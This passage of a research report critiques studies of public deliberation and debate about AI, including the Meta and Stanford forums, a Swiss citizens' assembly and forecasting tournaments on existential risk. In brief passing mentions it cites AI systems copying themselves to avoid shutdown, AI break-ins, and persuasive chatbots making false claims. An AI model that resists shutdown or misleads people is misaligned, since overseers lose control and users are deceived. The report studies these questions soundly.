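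Meeting in person could also help people to trust and like each other. Democrats and Republicans in Dallas warmed to each other a great deal, but they also shared meals and breaks over four days, and nobody has separated the effect of those from the effect of the discussions. Erik Santoro and David Broockman arranged one-to-one video calls between Democrats and Republicans who had never met. Pairs who talked about their idea of a perfect day came to like the other party much more, but the effect had faded within months. Talking about their political disagreements had no effect. Liking one another may therefore depend on small talk, which happens by itself at a weekend event but has to be planned online.

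The best evidence that an in-person conversation can change minds for a long time comes from door-to-door canvassing. Broockman and Kalla, who found that ordinary election canvassing rarely works, tested a method called deep canvassing in Miami. Canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes about transgender people, listened without judging, and asked voters to remember a time when someone had treated them badly for being different. Other voters had a conversation about recycling. Among the 501 people who came to the door, those who had the deep canvassing conversation were less prejudiced three months later and more likely to support a law against discrimination, even after hearing arguments against it.

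In a larger set of experiments, published in 2020, Kalla and Broockman studied conversations between 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. Arguments alone did not change voters' views on immigrants, but adding an exchange of personal stories had an effect that lasted at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 of a standard deviation, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The method also worked by phone, which suggests that being listened to matters more than meeting in person.

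Deep canvassing would be harder to use for AI risk because nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI. Almost everyone has felt judged, but personal stories about AI would tend to be about jobs, scams or children. Although deep canvassing is a good model of how to talk to a worried or dismissive stranger, it is a poor model of deliberation because the canvasser has a side and the voter does not hear the opposing case from anyone who holds it.

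Recent studies have replaced the other person with a chatbot. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory argued about it with a chatbot for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot about a political issue was some 40 to 50% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. The most persuasive versions made the most factual claims, and also more false ones. Conversation therefore seems to persuade people more than reading does, even when the other party is a chatbot. But these chatbots were trying to persuade, and a deliberation on AI risk that relied on one would have an obvious problem of trust.

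No study has measured separately how much of the in-person advantage comes from turnout, trust and persuasion. From this evidence, I would guess that most of it comes from turnout and attention, some from goodwill between people who disagree, and rather little from persuasion. An organiser could test this for AI fairly easily by recruiting people willing to take part either in person or by video, then randomly assigning them to one format, with the same booklet, experts and moderators in both. The organiser would need to track dropouts as well as the opinions of those who stay, because a video call that persuades just as well but loses a third of its participants would still be a worse event.

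## Public deliberations on AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Nobody appears to have run that trial on AI, but since 2023 organisers have held several large deliberative polls about AI and a few smaller assemblies. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which Fishkin directs, ran most of the polls, often with Meta. The polls with the best control groups took place online, and the in-person assemblies had no control group.

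### The 2023 Meta forum

In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave, including whether they should seem as human as possible, remember past conversations, or act as romantic partners. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of video discussions with 1,545 participants and a control group of another 1,108 people. Software managed the small groups, as in the online climate event described above.

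The polling company YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people from its panels, about 4,000 in each country. A third of them (5,476) said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as controls. Both groups had said they were interested in taking part, which makes this a better comparison than the one in Dallas, where the controls had only agreed to fill in surveys.

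Participants came to think better of AI, and this result got the most attention. The table shows the share who thought AI had a positive impact. The last column counts the policy proposals on which participants' ratings changed significantly more or less than the controls' did.

| Country | Positive before | Positive after | Proposals with a significant effect, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 7 |
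| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 8 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 11 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 4 |

Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on the 36 proposals, but not on the question about AI's impact. They tested the 4- to 9-point rises on that question only against the participants' own earlier answers. In Brazil, Germany and the United States, the rise passed the usual 5% test for ruling out chance but failed a stricter 1% test. A difference-in-differences test is harder to pass, because the controls' answers also vary by chance. If they varied as much as the participants' did, the rises in those three countries would no longer be statistically significant, even if the controls' average had not changed. Spain's would just pass. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, because opinion rose in all four countries. But the controls may also have become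 more positive about AI that autumn, in which case the forum caused less of the rise than the table suggests.

The results on the proposals are more solid, though less dramatic. Of 144 comparisons across the four countries, 30 were significant, when chance alone would produce about 7. The American result is the weakest, with 4 significant comparisons out of 36. If answers to the different proposals were unrelated, chance would produce at least that many about one time in ten. On most proposals in every country, people who had deliberated for a weekend did not change significantly more than people who had stayed at home. Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that didn't shift are also valuable, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable, but the surveys didn't measure the quality of opinions.

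Participants in all four countries lowered their ratings of a proposal for chatbots to seem as human as possible without the user being told. The average rating fell by between 0.4 and 0.7 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and each fall was statistically significant. But the average rating also fell by 0.5 among the German controls, who had read and discussed nothing. Brazil was the only country where participants' ratings fell significantly further than those of the controls.

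The German results need extra care because participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum, compared with at most three in any other country. Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on those 13 proposals, and in all five the gap shrank or reversed. Part of an initial gap like this is often due to chance and disappears when people answer again, and difference-in-differences counts that change as an effect. The largest German effect, 1.0 point, was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on organisations in the user's own country. About half of it came from participants' scores rising and half from controls' scores falling.

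The most convincing change was in views on consent. Compared with the controls, participants in every country became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. They became more willing to allow it if users know about it and can delete their history, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Both changes were significant in every country except Germany, where they could be due to chance. Participants had apparently learned to distinguish a practice from the conditions attached to it, much as the British GM groups wanted tests and regulation instead of a ban.

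Participants also learned some facts. The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (to state something false as if it were true) rose from 34% to 50%, and the share of Germans rose from 40% to 60%. Brazilians gained much less and did slightly worse on one of the five questions. On questions with a single right answer, fewer people chose "don't know" as scores rose, so people were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge rather than correcting mistakes.

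Between the two surveys, the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points. Chang and colleagues treat this as an effect of the forum. If so, some participants may have become more positive about AI because they had tried ChatGPT rather than because of what other participants said. However, in Spain and the United States, the share agreeing that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points.

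### Who turned up

Of the people the organisers invited, 39% took part, ranging from 32% in Brazil to 44% in Spain. Of the controls, who only had to complete a second survey, 74% did so. The two groups began as equally willing volunteers, but the participants were probably the keenest two-fifths of their group and the controls the keenest three-quarters of theirs. This could bias the result in either direction, because keen people may be more open to argument, or may have already thought about AI and have firmer views.

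The organisers could have avoided most of this problem by also sending the second survey to people who were invited but didn't attend. They sent it to every control but, among the invited, only to those who attended. With responses from the no-shows, they could have compared everyone invited with all the controls, then adjusted for turnout. For example, if ratings moved 0.2 of a point more among everyone invited than among controls, and 40% of those invited attended, the estimated effect of attending would be 0.5 of a point (0.2 ÷ 0.4), assuming the invitation had no effect on people who didn't attend.

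effect on those who attended = 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 points

This works only if the organisers randomly choose whom to invite and the invitation alone changes nobody's mind. Chang and colleagues write that people "were assigned" to the two groups but do not describe the assignment as random.

Chatbot users were overrepresented among the American participants, although Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative of their countries and YouGov weighted the results to match each population on age, sex and education. Before the forum, 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while a Pew Research Center survey that July found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. The forum shows how people already curious about chatbots respond to a weekend of discussion, and its results may not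 apply well to people who avoid them.

### Later forums with technology companies

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford repeated the exercise in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The subject was AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta counted 887 participants, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033.

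Most participants wanted agents to tell users what they were doing and to ask before remembering things about them. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that the largest rise in approval there, 17.9%, was for letting users choose and update what an agent remembers. Of the 570 Indians assigned to take part or serve as controls, only 271 completed the second survey.

Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by the research centre that houses the lab, reports that participants and controls had similar attitudes to AI before the event. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what the controls thought afterwards. Support for the idea that people will feel less lonely with AI rose in all four countries of the first forum, in 2023, but fell in this forum.

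The Industry-Wide Forum, one of two more forums held in November 2025, brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash as partners. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to such uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms to agents that guess. Neither this announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) includes before-and-after figures or a control group, so they show what people thought after a discussion but not what the discussion changed.

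The other forum concerned AI wearables, mainly glasses that can view and record what the wearer sees. About 300 Americans and 250 Indians took part, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. Indians leaned slightly towards letting governments make the rules for public places, while Americans preferred to let individuals decide. The detailed American results come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

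| What Americans thought | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed glasses that decide for themselves when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Opposed having no rules for AI glasses in public | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Wanted people to decide for themselves in public | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| Wanted governments to decide in public | 31.6% | 38.9% |

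The average ratings behind the first three rows changed significantly. The changes in the last two rows came mostly from people who first answered "don't know" and later picked a side. Support for letting people decide for themselves rose by 9 points and "don't know" fell by 9, while the average rating among those with an opinion barely changed. The same thing happened on a larger scale in South Korea's deliberation on nuclear power.

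A control group took both surveys, but the lab reports only the group's answers from before the forum, which matched the participants' on all but two proposals. Without the later answers, readers can't use the table to separate the effect of the forum from that of the news.

The knowledge results are more relevant to advanced AI than the views on glasses. The share of participants who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, rose from 51% to 79%. But the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works. Much of the argument that people could lose control of advanced AI depends on how these systems work, because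 developers train them instead of writing their behaviour line by line. So a group might well finish a weekend able to define frontier AI but unable to judge that argument.

The lab's report also brings together the question on AI's positive impact from the different forums.

| Forum | Country | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
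| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

In every country and every year, participants had a better opinion of AI after deliberating, though in South Africa the difference was negligible. American participants in 2025 started 11.6 points lower than those in 2023 and, even after deliberating, were less positive than the 2023 group had been before deliberating. Two years of news and experience had apparently lowered opinion by more than a weekend of deliberation raised it, but the two groups were different volunteers, so some of the fall may reflect who signed up. The lab is also inconsistent about whether the 2025 figure comes from the wearables forum or the Industry-Wide Forum.

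A separate deliberative poll, which had a control group, gives the best evidence that deliberation can cause the shift towards AI. In a study published in *AI & Society*, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked participants about using AI in decisions by public authorities, including where to settle refugees and whether to grant prisoners parole. After learning about these cases, participants supported using AI in such decisions more than they had before. However, support for a particular use of AI is narrower than a good opinion of AI in general, and neither is much evidence of what people fear from more powerful systems.

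Concern fell in the AI forums, whereas discussion of GM crops and nanotechnology tended to increase it. Part of the reason may be that participants in the AI forums could try the technology the same evening, while those in the American nanotechnology forum could not try a brain implant. The British GM groups also did much of their reading in newspapers during a hostile campaign, while the AI forums provided their own briefing.

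### The National Deliberation and Colorado's law

In 2024 Colorado passed an act to regulate AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in October 2025 on the proposals in that act. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, and the control groups had 273 and 67 people. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that build and use such systems.

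The samples were small for detecting a change of opinion. If answers wavered as much as in the invented example at the start, the margin of error would be about 9 points for the national difference-in-differences and 17 or 18 for the Colorado one. Only a very large effect would be detectable among the Coloradans, the people the law would cover. The lab's summary gives the samples and topics but no before-and-after figures, so it is not evidence that opinions changed.

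The law changed soon afterwards for other reasons. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), an advisory by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that industry had criticised the act from the start and that the governor called a special session in August 2025 to amend it. Lawmakers could agree only to postpone its start from February to June 2026. The governor then convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. In December the president issued an order criticising state laws of this kind, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the act.

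In May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the legislature replaced it with a lighter law that starts in January 2027. The table compares the two laws.

| Duty of companies that use AI for important decisions | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people before using it | Yes | Yes |
| Let people correct wrong data about them | Yes | Yes |
| Take steps to avoid discrimination by the system | Yes | No, but existing discrimination law applies |
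| Write a risk management policy | Yes | No |
| Assess the system's impact before using it | Yes | No |

Under the new law, a person who is refused a loan or a job after an automated decision can ask for a human to review it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy under which federal law might override the new version too.

The poll was well timed, because the governor was convening his working group that same month, but Arnold & Porter do not mention it in their account of why the law changed. People in Colorado may still have read the results, but a poll of 254 people was unlikely to have much influence compared with an industry campaign and a federal lawsuit. The case also shows organisers the risk of tying a deliberation to one bill. Participants may spend their time on an impact assessment that the legislature drops seven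 months later, leaving only their views on the general principle useful.

### Assemblies that met in person

The most carefully documented in-person exercise took place in Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 people from the French-speaking part of the country met over two weekends in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The University of Geneva was a partner, and the association Demoscan designed and ran the discussions.

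Participants spent the first weekend listening to experts and politicians, questioning them and drawing up a list of issues. On the second weekend they chose five issues and wrote proposals on them, editing the final text together on a large screen. They did all this without using AI. Their 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label certifying that a human made something, and a task force against AI-assisted cybercrime.

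The organisers also measured how volunteers differed from other people, which few organisers do. Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 said they were interested and free on all four days. The organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to correct imbalances in age, sex, education and politics.

| | All who answered (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Took part (40) |
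|---|---|---|---|
| Have a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Place themselves on the right (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than survey respondents, and the lottery partly corrected this. The third row has more to do with meeting in person, since Lausanne is in Vaud and people who lived nearby were more likely to volunteer. An online assembly would have avoided this problem, though it might have attracted people more comfortable with computers.

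The largest loss of participants came before the lottery, when nine in ten people who received the letter didn't answer, and nobody could measure the effect. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who didn't feel familiar enough with AI. Learning about AI would probably change these people's views the most, but a lottery among volunteers cannot include them.

In the organisers' final questionnaire, which 39 of the 40 participants completed, respondents reported a more favourable view of AI on average than at the start. The EPFL AI Center calls the shift statistically significant but does not give its size in the assembly's final report. There was no control group. Opinion shifted in the same direction in the online forums, which is weak evidence that meeting in person doesn't lead people to different views than meeting online.

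Attendance at the assembly was very high, compared with 39% at the 2023 Meta forum. The comparison makes the assembly look better than it should, because its organisers contacted people individually and replaced anyone who declined, while the Meta figure is a share of everyone invited.

Like the American universities that taught about GM crops, EPFL had a stake in the technology it was teaching about. The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, and one of its professors gave the main introduction to AI, which included Swiss AI projects. The participants then proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. They may have reached this view on the merits. In the earlier survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies, and participants scored EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. An outside expert would still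 have been a better choice for that lecture.

Britain's People's Panel on AI was much smaller, with 11 members. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have a say in how organisations use data, convened it in autumn 2023, when the government hosted the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Members attended public talks and debates held in London around the summit, discussed them with facilitators, and wrote seven recommendations. The first was for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as governments and experts.

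The recommendations show that people with no special background can follow a fast-moving policy debate for a few days and respond sensibly, but not how much the members' opinions changed. Even a perfect before-and-after survey would not help much, because in a group of 11, one person changing her mind would shift the result by 9 percentage points.

A Belgian citizens' panel described by Missions Publiques has the same limitation. It wrote nine messages to guide Belgian and European AI policy around the time the European Union was completing its AI Act.

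### What the sponsors chose to ask

Meta chose countries with many Meta users for the 2023 forum, and it sells AI glasses like those discussed at the wearables forum. The company has an obvious interest in participants leaving with a better opinion of AI. As a safeguard, advisory committees vetted the briefing materials. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers came from universities and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

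Participants in the company-sponsored deliberations turned against glasses that record on their own and chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user, although both might be profitable. Members of the Swiss assembly, which had no technology company as a sponsor, also came to view AI more favourably. Company sponsorship is therefore unlikely to explain all of the favourable shift, but the Swiss assembly is only a partial test because an AI research centre organised it.

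Software ran the discussions, and participants in the wearables forum could also ask a chatbot about the briefing. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), 57% did so in the United States and 85% in India. A pleasant, well-organised weekend with the help of AI could leave participants with a better opinion of AI. A fifth of the American participants agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. An organiser could test whether the software affects opinions by giving some groups a human moderator and printed material.

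The sponsors most clearly influenced the questions. Participants in the Meta forums decided how a chatbot should treat its user, what an agent should remember, and who should set the rules for glasses. None of the main proposals on glasses was about whether companies should sell them. Levidow made a similar complaint about the GM debates. Companies have good reason to ask customers how their products should work, but asking the public only about product settings does not amount to consulting it about AI policy as a whole.

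### Catastrophic risk was seldom on the agenda

Deliberations without company sponsors had somewhat wider agendas, but they too mostly covered kinds of AI that people already encounter. The Colorado poll covered automated decisions and left out generative AI. A poll in Taiwan, included in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, was about using AI to protect the integrity of information. The Stanford polls described here did not ask participants to weigh the arguments about whether advanced AI could escape human control.

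The Swiss case is the most revealing because the participants set the agenda. In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of the choices, more than twice the share for preventing unemployment and supporting workers. Yet the assembly made work one of its five issues and did not choose uncontrolled AI. Its report came closest to that topic in a line of the preamble that calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

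There are two plausible explanations. Participants may have considered the danger and preferred problems that Switzerland could act on, as the citizens' jury in Halifax preferred a problem in its own town, or they may have heard too little about it. The expert sessions that EPFL AI Center describes covered how AI works, what resources it needs, data security, governance and Switzerland's digital independence. EPFL AI Center doesn't mention a session on loss of control, or a debate between experts who disagree about it. Forty people are unlikely to write proposals on a danger that nobody has explained to them, even if many of them selected it in a questionnaire.

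Participants in the Stanford forums became more positive about AI's effect on their own lives, at work and at home. Their higher ratings don't show whether they also became less worried about catastrophe from more powerful systems.

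## In-person talks and expert debates about catastrophic AI risk

Unlike the Stanford forums, some public events have directly addressed whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and at least two of them polled the audience before and after.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand what people want better than earlier kinds of AI could. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

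Kestin and Soares asked the audience to fill in the same anonymous survey at the start and end. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies keep developing AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

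| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

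The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little before. Agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

Before the event, people who knew the arguments well and people who barely knew them gave similar estimates of the risk. Afterwards, the newcomers gave higher estimates than the people who already knew the arguments. If the event had only caught the newcomers up on the arguments, the two groups' estimates should have stayed close. Perhaps the case for catastrophe affects people most when they first hear it, and people who have known it longer have also heard more of the replies. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts got more out of the objections raised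 on stage. That may be true, but only two experts changed their answers.

### Weaknesses of the survey

The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The same event might change a typical audience's views more, since newcomers' views changed most and most of the public are newcomers. But the 15 people in the "a little" group also chose to attend, so they may have been unusually open to the talk's message.

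The lack of a control group matters less here than for the month-long nanotechnology forum, because the news rarely changes opinion within an hour. But without one, we can't tell which part of the hour had the effect. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people really moved up as often as observed than if they were equally likely to move up or down. This rules out random wavering, but an audience being polite to the speaker would have produced the same figure.

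Kestin and Soares also could not follow up with the same people a month later, because the survey collected no names or other identifying details.

Dropout probably exaggerated the effect a little. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 did not answer the second. If none of those 40 had changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

6.4 × 89 ÷ 129 = 4.4 points

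Soares gave the talk, wrote the book it promoted and co-wrote the study, and Kestin ran the conversation. To their credit, they report that the experts moved in the other direction, and they link to a recording of the event so anyone can judge how balanced it was. It is harder to know whether they would have published the survey if nobody's views had changed.

The answer scale may be a more serious problem than any of these. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. The seven midpoints average exactly 50%, so an audience picking at random would have had almost the same average as this audience had before the talk. People who have no idea also tend to choose the middle option, which here meant "roughly a coin flip". The median rose from 50% to 70%, which is only one step on the scale.

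People's estimates of such risks depend heavily on the format of the question. In a public survey that accompanied the forecasting tournament described below, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") than when they answered in percentages. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and an employee of the institute replied that the size of the gap had surprised the team. The direction in which the Harvard audience moved is therefore better evidence than the level it started from.

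An organiser could deal with most of these weaknesses cheaply by randomising who attends first, as suggested above for touring programmes. If more people sign up than the room can hold, a randomly chosen half could be invited to a repeat a month later. Everyone invited to either event, including no-shows, could answer the same survey between the two events. Someone with no stake in the result should analyse the answers.

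### Deliberation, or persuasion with questions?

The Harvard event was persuasion with audience questions, and fairly good for its kind, but it doesn't meet the definition of deliberation. The audience members didn't discuss the question with one another, and perhaps six or seven of them could ask something in 13 minutes. Kestin raised objections but didn't have to defend them, and nobody on stage was there to argue that the risk is small.

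The average rise of 6.4 points at Harvard was close to the 6.8-point rise from single articles and videos in the Existential Risk Observatory's first online test. The audiences and questions differed too much to conclude that attending in person adds nothing, but we see no sign here that it adds a lot.

Audiences can respond quite differently when opponents are in the room. In June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a live debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 67% of the audience supported the motion at the start. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence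 Debate* lists a final swing of 3 points against it, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That figure is the net swing, so more people may have changed their minds in opposite directions. It is also uncertain because, as a commenter on the LessWrong post noted, the voting system failed at the end and people had to vote by email, which some may not have bothered to do. The commenter also pointed out that 92% had said at the start that they could change their minds, and thought that most evidently hadn't.

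A 3-point swing under those conditions is close to no change. Still, one advocate answering a moderator raised the audience's estimates, while two advocates facing two opponents won no net support. We would expect this if the choice of speakers matters more than meeting in person.

No other before-and-after survey of an in-person talk, course or workshop on catastrophic AI risk from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. Organisers of courses and reading groups mostly report attendance, as noted above. So the direct evidence on in-person events comes from a survey of 89 people at one lecture and the disputed vote at one debate.

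### Experts who argued for months

People who know a lot about AI seem hard to persuade, even when the arguments about catastrophe are new to them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 machine learning researchers, engineers and AI safety specialists. They rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The warnings shifted opinion slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

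Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading a text for five minutes is also a weak test of how an evening of debate might change people's views.

Field found that the respondents least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. He infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, which is a version of the deficit model. But the correlation may instead arise because worried people read more about AI safety. His own experiment, in which reading changed little, does not support his inference.

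The Forecasting Research Institute has run two much longer tests, both mainly online. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics estimated the chances of disaster. They worked alone first, then in teams, where they read and criticised each other's written reasons. The institute offered prizes for reasons that helped others forecast better.

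The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group substantially changed the other's forecasts over four months.

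Karger and colleagues think that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody would be able to embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described more practical problems. One had waited more than a week for replies and never got to know a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another had wanted to set up calls, and doubted that people could discuss such complicated arguments in comment threads. According to a further comment, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out.

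In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a format that addressed most of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI and were recruited largely on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's view. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and other organisations. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

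The sceptics' median estimate that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence came partly from the news. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited a fact about the argument itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans arose.

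The two sides came to understand each other better but still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them.

### What the disagreement turned on

| Question | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final answer) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
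| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI has very severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics and the worried participants agreed that very capable AI was coming this century and could well go badly in the end, but they disagreed about how soon. The sceptics thought that AI systems would take far longer to surpass people in every respect, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond in time. They also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large animals that disappeared after a more intelligent species arrived.

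They also disagreed about evidence. Sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and said they would change their minds if they saw real systems behaving dangerously. The project looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The break-ins by AI models in 2026, described above, are closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than anything they could have seen in 2023.

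Scientists in other fields can resolve disagreements more easily because they can run an experiment together, but even they seldom convert each other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had tried adversarial collaboration said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

A persistent gap between probability estimates matters less for policy than it seems to. Several sceptics said that a 1% chance of such a disaster was already far too high, and one thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance exactly as they would to a 25% chance. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports a similar pattern from the 2022 tournament, where both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among the threats to humanity. Researchers who measure only the estimated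 probability of extinction in a deliberation on AI risk could miss an agreement about what to do.

### How the forecasts have fared

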